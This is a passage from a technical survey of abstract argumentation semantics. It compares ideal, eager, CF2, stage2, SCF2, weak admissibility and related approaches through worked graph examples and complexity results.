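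This result follows from the same reasoning as accepting a over the self-attacking b. In both graphs, an argument is accepted because it attacks an argument that no admissible set contains. That seems right when the attacked argument defeats itself, but more doubtful when it merely depends on a witness in an odd-length circle, who may still be reliable.

### Eager semantics

Every semi-stable extension is preferred, so an argument that belongs to all the preferred extensions also belongs to all the semi-stable ones. The eager extension therefore contains the ideal extension. Baroni and colleagues knew of no single-extension semantics that accepts more arguments than eager semantics.

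Eager semantics accepts more than ideal semantics in the added-argument example, where b attacks both its rival a and a self-attacking argument. Only {b} is semi-stable, so the eager extension is {b}. The preferred extensions {a} and {b} have no argument in common, so the ideal extension is empty and the tie between a and b remains.

Caminada illustrates the difference with the earlier graph in which x and y attack each other and y also breaks a cycle of three. The graph's preferred extensions are {x} and {y, b}. Only {y, b} is semi-stable, so eager semantics accepts y and b, while ideal semantics accepts nothing. Someone who agrees with Verheij that {y, b} is better informed may prefer the eager result.

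Eager semantics also has a technical drawback when an infinite graph has no semi-stable extensions. Every admissible set then trivially lies inside every semi-stable extension, so every preferred extension counts as an eager extension. The example from Caminada and Verheij has infinitely many eager extensions. Ideal semantics avoids this problem because preferred extensions always exist.

*Parametric Properties of Ideal Semantics* (Dvořák, Dunne and Woltran, 2011) treats all three approaches as cases of one method, which takes the largest admissible set contained in every extension of a chosen semantics. Complete semantics gives the grounded extension, preferred semantics gives the ideal extension, and semi-stable semantics gives the eager extension. The paper excludes stable semantics as a starting point because it may have no extensions.

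### How hard the ideal extension is to compute

Dunne shows how to construct the ideal extension from a batch of simpler questions.

1. For each argument, ask whether some admissible set contains it. These are NP questions, and none depends on the answer to another.
2. Keep the arguments that get the answer yes, provided that everything they attack and everything that attacks them gets the answer no.
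3. Remove any argument that the remaining ones don't defend. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

In Tom's case, the answer is yes for a, b and d, and no for c. The sightings drop out at step 2 because they attack each other, and d drops out at step 3 because no remaining argument attacks c. With three witnesses, the answer is yes only for q, which remains because it attacks p.

Constructing the ideal extension is complete for FP with parallel access to NP (FP^NP_∥), the class of problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can get instant answers to one batch of NP questions. Deciding whether a single argument is in the ideal extension belongs to the corresponding class for yes-or-no questions, Θ₂ᵖ. Dvořák and Dunne point out that, for this class, an algorithm can solve no more problems with the batch than with a logarithmic number of questions asked one after another.

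| | Deciding whether an argument is accepted |
|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial time |
| Preferred, credulous rule | NP-complete |
| Ideal | coNP-hard, in Θ₂ᵖ |
| Eager | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Preferred, sceptical rule | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

Under the usual assumptions in complexity theory, finding the whole ideal extension is easier than deciding whether one argument belongs to every preferred extension. Although the definition of the ideal extension mentions every preferred extension, Dunne's algorithm never has to find one. The sceptical rule requires ruling out any preferred extension that omits the argument, and even checking that a given set is preferred is hard. Eager semantics has a similar difficulty with semi-stable extensions.

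Dunne also gives strong evidence that deciding ideal acceptance is as hard as any problem in Θ₂ᵖ. Part of this evidence is a translation of logical formulas into graphs in which a particular argument is in the ideal extension if and only if the formula has exactly one solution. If the formula has no solution, nothing can defend the argument. If it has two, they support conflicting positions, and ideal semantics accepts neither.

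The computation is much easier when the arguments divide into two camps with no attacks inside either, as when two debaters attack only each other's arguments. Dunne proves that the ideal extension then contains every sceptically accepted argument, and that an algorithm can find this extension in polynomial time. One preferred extension contains everything that the second camp can defend, but only the sceptically accepted arguments from the first. Attacks on the first camp come from the second, and only the first camp can answer them, so its sceptically accepted arguments defend one another. The same holds for the second camp. Tom's case doesn't divide this way, because a, b and c would need three camps.

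## SCC-recursive semantics and CF2

A semantics that accepts t in the self-attack example cannot require defence against every attack. Stage semantics drops this requirement throughout the graph, so it can leave out an argument that nothing attacks. CF2 semantics also drops it, but works through the graph in the direction of the attacks. An argument accepted early removes the later arguments it attacks, and later arguments cannot change the choices available earlier.

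### Strongly connected components

Two arguments belong to the same strongly connected component (SCC) if a chain of attacks leads from each to the other. An argument that shares no cycle with any other argument forms a component of its own. Every argument belongs to exactly one component. Ralph's Sunday has three components with one argument each. The witness example has two components, {a, b, c} and {p, q}.

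Attacks between two components run only one way. Suppose x attacks y, which is in another component, and some argument in y's component attacks one in x's. We could then follow attacks from x to y, through y's component to the returning attack, and through x's component back to x, so x and y would be in the same component. The same reasoning rules out longer cycles through several components.

We can therefore order the components of a finite graph so that every attack between them goes from an earlier component to a later one. In the witness example, {a, b, c} comes before {p, q} because c attacks p and neither p nor q attacks back.

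### Building an extension in order

Baroni, Giacomin and Guida (2005), in *SCC-recursiveness*, use this order to build extensions piece by piece:

1. Split the graph into its strongly connected components.
2. In each component that no other component attacks, choose a set of arguments by some fixed rule.
3. Delete every argument in the later components that the chosen set attacks.
4. Split what is left of the later components again, since a deletion may have broken a cycle, and repeat.

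If the rule allows several choices at step 2, each one leads to its own extension or extensions.

Step 4 matters, for example, in the graph where x and y attack each other, y attacks a, and a, b and c form a cycle of three. Let the rule be to choose any maximal conflict-free set. The first component is {x, y}, so we choose x or y. Choosing y deletes a, which leaves b with no attackers. We accept b and delete c, which b attacks, and get {y, b}. Choosing x deletes nothing from the cycle, so we accept any one of its members and get {x, a}, {x, b} or {x, c}. Stable semantics would not allow x to be accepted.

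### The base function

The rule for choosing within a component is called the base function. It sometimes needs to know about attacks from outside the component that earlier choices left unanswered. If E is the set of accepted arguments and K is a component, E sorts the members of K into three groups:

- K_D contains the arguments that E attacks from outside K.
- K_P contains the arguments that E does not attack from outside K, but that have an attacker outside K which E doesn't attack either.
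- K_U contains the rest. E attacks all their attackers from outside K, if they have any.

The procedure deletes K_D and keeps the other two groups. It also records which arguments are in K_U, and we can call these the cleared arguments. If G is a graph and C is its set of cleared arguments, the scheme allows E in two cases:

- G has a single component (or no arguments), and the base function allows E for G and C.
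- G has several components, and for each component K, the scheme allows E ∩ K for the graph on K_P ∪ K_U, with K_U ∩ C as the cleared arguments.

Every argument starts as cleared. The intersection K_U ∩ C prevents an argument that loses this status in one round from regaining it in the next.

A semantics is SCC-recursive if some base function produces its extensions in this way. Dung's semantics all qualify, and Baroni and Giacomin give these base functions for three of them:

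- **Complete:** the admissible sets of cleared arguments that contain every cleared argument they defend.
- **Preferred:** the largest admissible sets of cleared arguments.
- **Grounded:** the set {x} if the graph consists only of a cleared argument x that doesn't attack itself, and otherwise the empty set.

With three witnesses, the preferred base function can only return the empty set for {a, b, c}. The attack from c on p is then unanswered, so only q is cleared. But p stays in the graph, where q can attack it. The admissible sets on {p, q} are ∅, {p} and {q}, and {q} is the largest that contains only cleared arguments, so the bystander's report is accepted. The grounded base function again returns the empty set, because the component {p, q} has two arguments.

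The base function fully defines a semantics of this kind by specifying what it does with a single component. The semantics' extensions all contain the grounded extension if and only if the base function accepts a lone, cleared argument that doesn't attack itself. A semantics that meets this condition can't drop an unattacked argument, whereas stage semantics can.

### Four ways to treat the witnesses alike

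Baroni and Giacomin use the scheme to look for a semantics that gives the bystander the same status whether there are three witnesses or four. They compare four candidates, two of which keep Dung's requirement of defence.

AD1 uses preferred extensions when every argument in the component is cleared, and otherwise accepts none of the component's arguments. With three witnesses, p is not cleared, so AD1 accepts neither p nor q. With four witnesses, AD1 yields the three preferred extensions, which have no argument in common. The bystander's report is no longer sceptically accepted in either case.

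But AD1 does not help when the whole graph is one component. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a, and c and a further argument x attack each other. The only preferred extension is {a, x}, in which x defends both itself and a against c. Now suppose the cycle has four arguments, so that c attacks d, d attacks a, and x and d attack each other. The preferred extensions are then {a, c, x} and {b, d}. The sceptical rule accepts x in the first graph but not in the second, so the result again depends on the length of the cycle.

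AD2 adds to AD1 the condition that if an argument attacks the chosen set, the set must contain all of that argument's attackers. The set {a, x} fails because b also attacks c and is not in the set, so AD2 accepts nothing in the first graph. Both extensions of the second graph meet the condition. Outside the recursive scheme, this condition can exclude even arguments that nothing attacks.

All AD1 and AD2 extensions are complete extensions, so neither semantics can accept a member of an isolated odd cycle, or t in the self-attack example. CF1 and CF2 do not require defence within a component. CF1 chooses maximal conflict-free sets from the cleared arguments, while CF2 chooses them from all the arguments that survive deletion, cleared or not.

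| | AD1 | AD2 | CF1 | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of three | ∅ | ∅ | {a}, {b}, {c} | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| The cycle with x added | {a, x} | ∅ | {a, x}, {b, x}, {c} | {a, x}, {b, x}, {c} |
| Three witnesses | ∅ | ∅ | {a, q}, {b, p}, {b, q}, {c, q} | the same, and {a, p} |
| Self-attack example | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | {t} |

Baroni and Giacomin arrived at maximal conflict-free sets by analogy. When a and b attack each other and both attack a third argument, one extension contains a and another contains b, and both exclude the third argument. A cycle of three that attacks an outside argument should work the same way, with three extensions that each contain one member of the cycle. In both cases, these one-member sets are the maximal conflict-free sets of the cycle. The analogy covers only short cycles, and CF2 has problems with longer ones.

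### What CF2 does with the examples

Because CF2 ignores which arguments are cleared, it has a shorter definition. Gaggl and Woltran (2013), in *The cf2 argumentation semantics revisited*, state it in two clauses. A set S is a CF2 extension of a graph if one of the following holds:

- The graph has a single component, and S is a maximal conflict-free set.
- The graph has several components, and for each component K, S ∩ K is a CF2 extension of what is left of K after deleting the arguments that S attacks from outside K.

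The five extensions for three witnesses follow directly. The maximal conflict-free sets of {a, b, c} are {a}, {b} and {c}.

1. If we choose a, neither p nor q has an accepted attacker. They attack each other, so we may accept either one: {a, p} or {a, q}.
2. If we choose b, both survive again: {b, p} or {b, q}.
3. If we choose c, it attacks p, which leaves only q: {c, q}.

No argument belongs to all five extensions, so CF2 accepts nothing sceptically. CF1 differs only in the first case, where c is neither accepted nor attacked, so p isn't cleared and CF1 excludes p.

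With four witnesses, CF2 gives the three preferred extensions and again accepts nothing sceptically. With a single witness who denies their own reliability, it gives {p} and {q}. CF2 never settles the question about the rain, however many witnesses are in the circle, because some choice of witnesses always omits the one argument that attacks p, and either report can then be accepted.

In the self-attack example, {s} is the first component. Its only conflict-free subset is the empty set, so no accepted argument attacks t, and CF2 accepts t. Under CF1, t isn't cleared because it has an unanswered attacker. Baroni and Giacomin prefer CF2 to the other three on this point. Under CF2, an argument that an extension leaves out cannot block anything in a later component.

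In the added-argument example, the CF2 extensions are {a} and {b}, just as they were before c was added. The first component is {a, b}, so we choose a or b. The self-attacker c comes next, and its only conflict-free set is empty whether or not b has deleted it. CF2 also keeps the unattacked argument that stage semantics dropped in the graph where a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks itself. It accepts a first and deletes b, so the only extension is {a}.

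These results reflect directionality, which CF2 satisfies in finite graphs. Every stable extension is also a CF2 extension. Baroni and colleagues note in their survey that every preferred extension is contained in some CF2 extension. So any set of arguments that can be accepted together under preferred semantics can also be accepted together under CF2, although CF2 may add arguments to that set and may allow other sets too.

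CF2 doesn't solve every problem with self-attackers. In the elephant example, it ignores the self-attacking argument about Robert and accepts that the elephant is pink, the same result as deleting that argument. Gaggl and Woltran acknowledge that admissibility can be crucial when a system builds its arguments from other information, and the elephant example is such a case.

### The cycle of six

The best-known objection to CF2 concerns a cycle of six arguments, in which a₁ attacks a₂, a₂ attacks a₃, and so on until a₆ attacks a₁. The graph is a single component, so its CF2 extensions are its maximal conflict-free sets. There are five:

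- {a₁, a₃, a₅} and {a₂, a₄, a₆}
- {a₁, a₄}, {a₂, a₅} and {a₃, a₆}

The first two are stable, and they are also the only preferred extensions. The other three each contain two opposite arguments. For example, {a₁, a₄} attacks a₂ and a₅, but it doesn't attack a₃, which attacks a₄, or a₆, which attacks a₁. The set is maximal because adding any other argument would create a conflict, but it defends neither of its members.

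Some gap of this kind is unavoidable in an odd cycle, but it could be avoided here because two stable extensions are available. Dvořák and Gaggl object that CF2 is meant to treat odd and even cycles equally, yet gives a noticeably different result for an even one.

A little counting shows when the extra sets appear. As we go round a cycle, the members of a maximal conflict-free set are always two or three places apart. One place apart would be a conflict, and a gap of four would leave room for another member. A step of two leaves out one argument, which the set attacks. A step of three leaves out two, and the set attacks only the first of them. So we are asking which combinations of twos and threes add up to the length of the cycle:

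- A cycle of four allows only 2 + 2.
- A cycle of six allows 2 + 2 + 2 and also 3 + 3.
- A cycle of eight allows 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 and also 2 + 3 + 3. It has ten maximal conflict-free sets, and only two of them are stable.

An odd cycle needs at least one step of three. The shortest odd cycle that can have more than one has nine arguments, since nine can be split into 3 + 3 + 3 as well as 2 + 2 + 2 + 3.

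The extra sets can change a verdict outside the cycle. Suppose that witnesses accuse one another of unreliability in a circle. Let a₁ be A's accusation against B, a₂ be B's accusation against C, and so on. Let j be an argument that a car was red, which relies on the word of both B and C. Both a₁ and a₂ attack j. Since B calls C unreliable, we can hardly rely on both. With four witnesses, every CF2 extension contains a₁ or a₂, so none accepts j. With six, one extension contains a₃ and a₆ but no other accusations, so it accepts j. CF2 therefore gives different verdicts for different numbers of witnesses, even when both numbers are even.

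### Stage2

Dvořák and Gaggl's repair, stage2, keeps the recursive scheme but changes the base function to select stage extensions, the conflict-free sets with maximal range, within each component. In the cycle of six, the range of {a₁, a₄} contains four arguments and that of {a₁, a₃, a₅} contains all six, so stage2 selects only the two stable sets. More generally, stage2 gives the stable extensions in every finite graph whose stable and preferred extensions coincide.

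Every stage2 extension is also a CF2 extension. In the witness, self-attack and added-argument examples, the two semantics give the same extensions. Stage2 also inherits the advantages of the SCC-recursive scheme. Each of its extensions contains the grounded extension, and in a finite graph a later component can't affect the verdict on an earlier one.

A single extra attack can remove this protection by merging two components. In the added-argument example, a third person said that Nixon was a pacifist and that nobody should trust anything they say. That argument, c, conflicts with b, so c and b should attack each other. Adding the attack from c to b puts a, b and c in one component. Stage2 then compares ranges across all three and accepts only {b}, because b attacks c and a does not. The worthless argument has again hurt the side it was meant to help. CF2 keeps the tie between a and b, since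 {a} and {b} are both maximal conflict-free sets.

Stage2 doesn't fix the claim about the car in odd cycles either. With three witnesses, the extension that contains only C's accusation against A leaves j without an accepted attacker, so stage2 accepts j there. When the number of witnesses is even, stage2 rejects j in every extension. If we drop defence for odd cycles, we have to overlook an accusation that may matter later in some extension, whichever maximal conflict-free sets we choose.

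### Gabbay's equations

Gabbay (2012), in *The Equational Approach to CF2 Semantics*, raises the more basic objection that a conflict-free set depends only on which arguments conflict, not on which attacks which. He imagines a judge who faces a circular dispute and merely lists the obvious options, when we wanted a decision such as "this argument isn't serious". He also calls CF2 "overkill", because the additional sets it produces for a long even cycle don't help break the cycle.

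His alternative turns a graph into a system of equations. Each argument is a variable between 0 and 1, and its value depends on its attackers:

x = 1 − max(y₁, …, yₖ), where y₁, …, yₖ are the attackers of x

An argument with no attackers has the value 1. In a solution, 1 means in, 0 means out, and any value in between means undecided. These solutions correspond to Dung's complete extensions. For a cycle of three arguments, the equations are a = 1 − c, b = 1 − a and c = 1 − b, and the only solution gives each argument the value ½.

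To break the cycle, Gabbay forces a chosen argument to 0. Adding a = 0 to the three equations would contradict them, since they already imply a = ½, so he replaces the first one with a = (1 − c)Z and sets Z = 0. This gives a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, so the extension is {b}. It has the same effect as adding an unattacked argument that attacks a, as e did in Young's example. Forcing b or c to 0 gives the other two extensions.

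The results depend on which arguments we may force to 0. Gabbay considers sets that contain at least one member of every cycle, and one of his rules allows only those with the fewest members. In the cycle of six, one argument is enough. Setting a₆ to 0 makes a₁, a₃ and a₅ equal to 1, and each other choice gives either {a₁, a₃, a₅} or {a₂, a₄, a₆}. The rule therefore produces exactly the preferred extensions for an isolated even cycle, and it still resolves odd cycles.

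CF2 is another special case. It chooses a maximal conflict-free set in a component that no other component attacks, and forces the component's other arguments to 0. The chosen arguments then become 1, because all their attackers are 0. To get {a₁, a₄}, for example, it forces the other four arguments to 0, although forcing one is enough to break the cycle.

Forcing as few arguments as possible to 0 is not always a good rule, though. Suppose a, b, c and d form a cycle of four, and d and x attack each other. Only d belongs to both cycles, so forcing it alone to 0 breaks both. The rule therefore always rejects d and gives {a, c, x}, while preferred semantics also allows {b, d}. A witness in d's position would lose for being involved in two disputes at once, which has no bearing on whether the witness is right. Gabbay holds that the choice of rule should be justified by the application. That answers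 the complaint about the judge, but it means the equations alone don't settle what to accept.

### Self-attackers that join components together

CF2 prevents a self-attacker from blocking arguments in later components, but the self-attacker can still affect the result by creating a cycle. Suppose that a attacks b. This graph has one CF2 extension, {a}. Now add g, which attacks itself and a, and let both a and b attack g. The attacks from a to b, from b to g and from g to a make the whole graph one component, and its maximal conflict-free sets are {a} and {b}. Both sets are therefore CF2 extensions, even though b does not attack a, and a attacks g. Preferred semantics, stage semantics and stage2 all give only {a}.

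A theorem by Gaggl and Woltran explains why such effects are hard to avoid. For any two different graphs, we can add the same third graph to both so that their CF2 extensions differ. Every attack, even one between two self-attackers, therefore matters in some context, because it may connect two components. Gaggl and Woltran found no other prominent semantics with this property, but Dvořák and Gaggl later proved that stage2 also has it.

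In *SCF2*, Cramer and van der Torre propose a variant of CF2 designed around two new principles and informed by experiments on how people judge arguments. The first principle is that deleting an argument should not change the extensions if every extension attacks it. CF2 violates this in the example, where {a} and {b} both attack g. The second is that if no odd cycle passes through an argument or any of its attackers, an extension that contains none of those attackers must contain the argument. The set {a₁, a₄} violates this because it contains neither a₃ nor its only attacker, a₂. Cramer and van der Torre show that no earlier semantics satisfies both principles.

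SCF2 modifies CF2 by first deleting all self-attacking arguments and then, within each component, allowing only the conflict-free sets that satisfy the second principle. With these changes, it gives {a} in the graph with g and only the two stable extensions in the cycle of six. It also keeps the Nixon tie that stage2 loses when c attacks b.

Despite these improvements, the older objections to deletion still apply to SCF2. It still accepts that Robert's elephant is pink and treats a cycle of three as CF2 does, so it accepts j in one extension when there are three witnesses. In the master's thesis *Analysis and Implementation of scf2 Argumentation Semantics*, Khuziakhmetova determined the computational complexity of SCF2 and wrote a program that computes its extensions.

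### CF2 without the recursion

The recursive definition is awkward to work with, and Gaggl and Woltran suggest that this is why researchers somewhat neglected CF2. Their alternative checks a set S by first collecting the arguments that the procedure would delete:

1. Start with an empty set D.
2. Add to D every argument x that some other argument y in S attacks, provided that no path leads from x back to y without passing through D.
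3. Repeat until D stops growing.
4. Delete D from the graph, and then delete all attacks between different components of what remains.

S is a CF2 extension if and only if it is conflict-free in the original graph and maximal conflict-free in the graph that results from step 4.

An attack justifies a deletion only if its target has no path back to the attacker, which means the two are in different components. As D grows, paths disappear and more attacks qualify. For example, let S = {y, b} in the graph where y attacks one member of a cycle of three. In the first round, a enters D because y attacks it and it has no path back to y. Although b attacks c, c stays because it can reach b through a. Deleting a removes that path, so c enters D in the second round. Only b, x and y remain, and x and y attack each other, so {y, b} is a maximal conflict-free set among them.

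This version shows why a computer can check a CF2 extension quickly. D can grow at most once per argument, and the computer can test whether a conflict-free set is maximal by trying to add each remaining argument separately. This test doesn't work for preferred extensions, because several arguments may be admissible only when added together.

| | Checking an extension | Credulous acceptance | Sceptical acceptance |
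|---|---|---|---|
| CF2 | polynomial time | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | coNP-complete | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stage2 | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

Under the usual complexity assumptions, CF2 is therefore easier than preferred semantics for sceptical acceptance, and stage2, which gives better results on the cycle of six, is one complexity level harder than CF2.

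Deciding acceptance is easier on some kinds of graph. If a finite graph has no cycles, CF2 and stage2 both give the grounded extension. Dvořák and Gaggl found fast algorithms for graphs whose arguments split into two sets with no attacks within either. Having no even cycles doesn't make the problem easier, although it leaves preferred semantics with a single extension. Under CF2, an odd cycle allows a choice of which arguments to accept, as an even one does, so a cycle of three can represent a true-or-false variable. The problem can be hard even when deleting one argument would remove every cycle. In Dvořák and Gaggl's proof, that argument attacks itself and lies on many cycles.

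### Infinite graphs

The recursion ends on a finite graph because each round works on smaller pieces, but it may never end on an infinite graph, which can lose arguments forever and still have infinitely many left. *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) starts from this problem, which Baumann and Spanring discovered.

A graph of the following kind shows what goes wrong. It has two infinite series of arguments, b₁, b₂, … and a₁, a₂, …:

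- Each b attacks the a with the same number.
- Each a attacks the b with the next number, and every a after the first attacks the a before it.

Nothing attacks b₁, and all the other arguments form a single component. We accept b₁ and delete a₁. Now nothing attacks b₂, so we accept it and delete a₂, and so on. After any number of rounds, the remaining graph still has two components, so we never reach the case where the definition applies the base function to the whole graph. CF2 therefore doesn't determine whether the set of all the b's is an extension, even though this set is the grounded extension and is also stable.

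Andrews and San Mauro offer two solutions. One is to continue the recursion on whatever remains after all the finite rounds. This gives the expected answer for the b's and agrees with CF2 wherever CF2 gives an answer. It is also equivalent to applying Gaggl and Woltran's definition to infinite graphs. The disadvantage is that the number of rounds may be any countable ordinal, even when each argument has only finitely many attackers. The grounded extension never needs more than one infinite sequence of rounds in such graphs.

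The other solution is to split the graph into components only once. This gives the semantics cf1.5, or stg1.5 if the base function uses stage extensions. We still delete the arguments that earlier choices attack, but we don't split the remainder again. This avoids the endless recursion but loses some of the recursion's benefits. If we keep just the first four pairs in the example, CF2 allows only {b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄}. Under cf1.5, once b₁ has removed a₁, we may choose any maximal conflict-free set from the rest, including {a₂, a₄}. So {b₁, a₂, a₄} is an extension, even though it leaves out b₂, whose only attacker, a₁, has been removed. Stg1.5 gives the right answer here, but it too can omit members of the grounded extension in other graphs.

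Neither solution preserves directionality in all infinite graphs. If each numbered argument attacks all those with smaller numbers, the numbered arguments have no stable extension, and no extension under any of these semantics either. If we add x and y, which attack each other, and x also attacks all the numbered arguments, the only extension is {x}. Although nothing outside {x, y} attacks x or y, y is rejected because accepting it would leave the numbered arguments without an extension. Stable semantics has this fault in finite graphs too, but CF2 avoids it there.

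Andrews and San Mauro prove that cf1.5 and stg1.5 always have an extension and satisfy directionality when each argument has only finitely many attackers. As with semi-stable extensions, the proof uses the compactness theorem, so each condition has to be a finite formula. But a maximal conflict-free set may omit an argument because that argument attacks a member of the set. Since an argument may attack infinitely many others, stating this condition directly could take an infinite formula. Andrews and San Mauro therefore order the arguments so that each attacks only finitely many earlier ones, and look for a set that a greedy procedure could build in that order.

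The transfinite version of stage2 can fail to have an extension even in these graphs, so it also lacks directionality there. Andrews and San Mauro left open whether the transfinite version of CF2 always has an extension in these graphs and whether it is directional there.

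## Weak admissibility and other ways to discount self-defeating attackers

CF2 accepts t in the self-attack example because it does not require defence inside each component. Weak admissibility still requires defence, but against fewer attackers. Baumann and colleagues hold that a set of arguments has to defend against an attacker only if a reasoner could accept that attacker. It is difficult to identify these attackers without already knowing which arguments are acceptable.

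### The reduct and the definition

Suppose a reasoner accepts a set E in a graph G. The reduct of G, written Gᴱ, contains the arguments that are still open. These are the arguments outside E that E does not attack, together with the attacks among them:

Gᴱ = G restricted to A \ range(E)

In *Comparing Weak Admissibility Semantics to their Dung-style Counterparts*, Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht show that the reduct also gives a short way to state Dung's definitions. A conflict-free set E is admissible if Gᴱ contains no attacker of E, and stable if Gᴱ is empty. Weak admissibility allows attackers in the reduct as long as nobody could accept them there:

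E is weakly admissible in G if E is conflict-free and no weakly admissible set of Gᴱ contains an attacker of E.

The definition refers to itself, but on a finite graph the checking always ends, because any nonempty set has a reduct smaller than the original graph. The empty set has no attackers, so it is always weakly admissible. The maximal weakly admissible sets are the weakly preferred extensions.

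In the self-attack example, s attacks itself and t. The reduct for {t} contains only s, which belongs to no conflict-free set, so {t} is weakly admissible. If s did not attack itself, {s} would be weakly admissible in the reduct, and {t} would correctly be rejected.

Now let a attack b, b attack c, and c attack a. The reduct for {a} removes a and b, which leaves c with no attackers. So {c} is weakly admissible in the reduct, and since c attacks a, {a} is not weakly admissible. By symmetry, {b} and {c} also fail in the full framework, so only the empty set is weakly admissible.

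If c also attacks an outside argument t, the reduct for {t} is the whole cycle. As we just saw, no weakly admissible set of the cycle contains c, so {t} is weakly admissible. But if we add an unattacked argument u that attacks b, then {u, c} is admissible in the reduct for {t}. Every admissible set is weakly admissible, so c's attack now counts and {t} is no longer weakly admissible.

### Three attackers, three verdicts

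In the three-attackers example, a, b and c form a cycle, each of them attacks d, and d attacks e. Checking the candidates takes four steps:

1. {d} attacks only e, so its reduct is the cycle. No weakly admissible set of the cycle contains a, b or c, so {d} is weakly admissible.
2. {e} attacks nothing, so its reduct contains a, b, c and d. By the reasoning in step 1, {d} is weakly admissible there. Since d attacks e, {e} fails.
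3. {a} attacks b and d, which leaves c and e with no attackers. Since c attacks a, {a} fails, and so do {b} and {c}.
4. {a, e} leaves only c, which attacks a, so it fails as well. The same goes for {b, e} and {c, e}.

The only weakly preferred extension is {d}, so d is accepted and e is rejected. Under CF2, d is rejected and e is accepted, because every extension contains one member of the cycle, and any member defeats d, leaving e acceptable.

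| Semantics | Extensions | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, grounded, preferred, ideal, semi-stable, eager | ∅ | undecided | undecided |
| Stable | none | no verdict | no verdict |
| Stage, CF2, stage2, SCF2 | {a, e}, {b, e}, {c, e} | rejected | accepted |
| Weakly preferred | {d} | accepted | rejected |

None of these semantics allows two of a, b and c to be accepted together. They rest on different assumptions about the three as a group, and each assumption is right in some scenario.

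CF2's verdict is right if one of the three must be correct. Arisaka and Dauphin's board meeting example is close to this, since the bankruptcy proposal is wrong whichever director is right.

Weak admissibility is right if none of the three attackers can be correct. Suppose d is Lesley's report that a shop was open, and e is the argument that it was shut because it was Sunday. John, Robin and Mary each make a single statement, which says both that Lesley is unreliable and that another person's statement is false. John's is about Robin's statement, Robin's is about Mary's, and Mary's is about John's. If Lesley is unreliable, each statement is true exactly when the next one is false, which is impossible in a circle of three. If Lesley is reliable, all three statements are false. So they give us no coherent reason to doubt Lesley.

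If the three speakers instead call one another unreliable, as the witnesses did, one of them may be right about Lesley, or we may have no reason to believe any of them. It then seems best to leave d and e undecided, as the admissibility-based semantics do. All three stories have the same graph, so whoever chooses the semantics has to know which kind of story the graph represents.

### Sustainable and tolerant semantics

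*Two approaches to the problems of self-attacking arguments and general odd-length cycles* (Bodanza and Tohmé, 2009) proposed two semantics that compare sets of arguments directly. *Defining Defense in Abstract Argumentation from Scratch* (Blümel, 2022) gives their definitions in an easily applied form. A set E is at least as cogent as a set D if E is admissible in the graph that contains only the arguments of E and D. E is cogent if it is at least as cogent as every set that is at least as cogent as E. The sustainable extensions are the largest cogent sets.

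This amounts to deleting all self-attackers and then using preferred semantics. A self-attacker never belongs to a set that is at least as cogent as another, so it can't count against E. But if an ordinary argument y attacks E and E has no reply, then {y} is at least as cogent as E, but not vice versa. Sustainable semantics therefore accepts t in the self-attack example, still requires Dung's defence against all other attackers, and handles longer odd cycles as preferred semantics does.

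Tolerant semantics covers those cycles by allowing indirect replies. One set beats another if it is at least as cogent as the other, but not vice versa. If D beats E, E still survives that challenge if there is a chain of sets from D to E in which each set beats the one before it. In a cycle of three, {c} beats {a}, but {b} beats {c} and {a} beats {b}, so {a} survives. The tolerant extensions are the largest sets that survive every challenge in this way.

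Blümel shows that the chains can also help an argument for irrelevant reasons. Suppose w attacks x, x attacks y, and y attacks z. Here y should need w's help to answer x. But {w, z} beats {x}, and {y} beats {w, z} by attacking z, so {y} survives alone. It would not survive alone if y attacked nothing.

### Undecidedness blocking

Dondio and Longo change the rules for labels instead. In a complete labelling, an argument with an undecided attacker can't be in, so indecision spreads from each argument to the next. They let a reasoner stop it. As Blümel states the rules, an argument that is in has no attacker that is in, and an argument that is out has at least one. An undecided argument has an undecided attacker and none that is in. So if all of an argument's attackers are undecided, the reasoner may either accept it or leave it undecided. In terms of sets, the extensions are the conflict-free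 sets that contain every argument they defend:

S ∩ S⁺ = ∅ and F(S) ⊆ S

This drops the requirement S ⊆ F(S), so a set no longer has to defend its members.

The rule also discounts attackers that are not self-defeating. In the case of Tom's flat, two conflicting sightings (a and b) attack the default argument that he was at home (c), which attacks the argument that the flat was empty (d). Under this rule, a reasoner may leave both sightings undecided and accept that Tom was at home. That could suit a court that ignores evidence until someone has proved it, but it is a poor rule for anyone who thinks one of the sightings is probably right.

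In the three-attackers example, the largest extensions are {d} and {e}. To get {e}, the reasoner leaves d undecided along with the cycle and stops the indecision from spreading at e instead of at d. Blümel finds this counterintuitive, because d's attackers are stuck in a contradiction while e's attacker is an acceptable argument. Dondio and Longo's own solution works through the strongly connected components in order and stops indecision as early as possible, which favours d.

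Two variants of weak admissibility also use that order. Qualified semantics applies a standard semantics within each component and counts an attack from an earlier component only if the attacker is accepted. Semi-qualified semantics also counts the attack if some other extension accepts the attacker. Both accept d here. But they still require ordinary defence within a component, so a self-attacker can still block an argument that shares a cycle with it. If s attacks itself and t, t attacks u, and u attacks s, qualified semantics based on preferred extensions accepts nothing, while weak admissibility accepts t.

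The table gives the largest extensions under each approach, using the basic form of undecidedness blocking:

| | Weak admissibility | Sustainable | Tolerant | Undecidedness blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attack example | {t} | {t} | {t} | {t} |
| Cycle of three | ∅ | ∅ | {a}, {b}, {c} | ∅ |
| Three attackers | {d} | ∅ | {a, e}, {b, e}, {c, e} | {d}, {e} |
| Three witnesses | {p}, {q} | {q} | the same five as CF2 | {p}, {q} |
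| Tom's flat | {a, d}, {b, d} | the same two | the same two | the same two, and {c} |

### Objections to weak admissibility

Weak admissibility handles the witnesses better than preferred semantics. With three witnesses, it allows either report about the rain, because no weakly admissible set contains the accusation against p. With four, it gives the usual preferred extensions, so the sceptical rule accepts nothing in either case.

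Parity still matters in other cases. If we add a fourth argument to the circle in the three-attackers example, and it attacks d too, the graph has no odd cycle. Baumann and colleagues prove that weakly preferred and preferred extensions coincide in such graphs. Each extension now contains two of the four attackers, so d is rejected and e is accepted. The extra attacker reverses both verdicts under weakly preferred semantics, whereas under preferred semantics d and e only go from undecided to decided. Someone who shares Bench-Capon's view of odd and even cycles will welcome this, but for others it is a worse case than the witnesses example.

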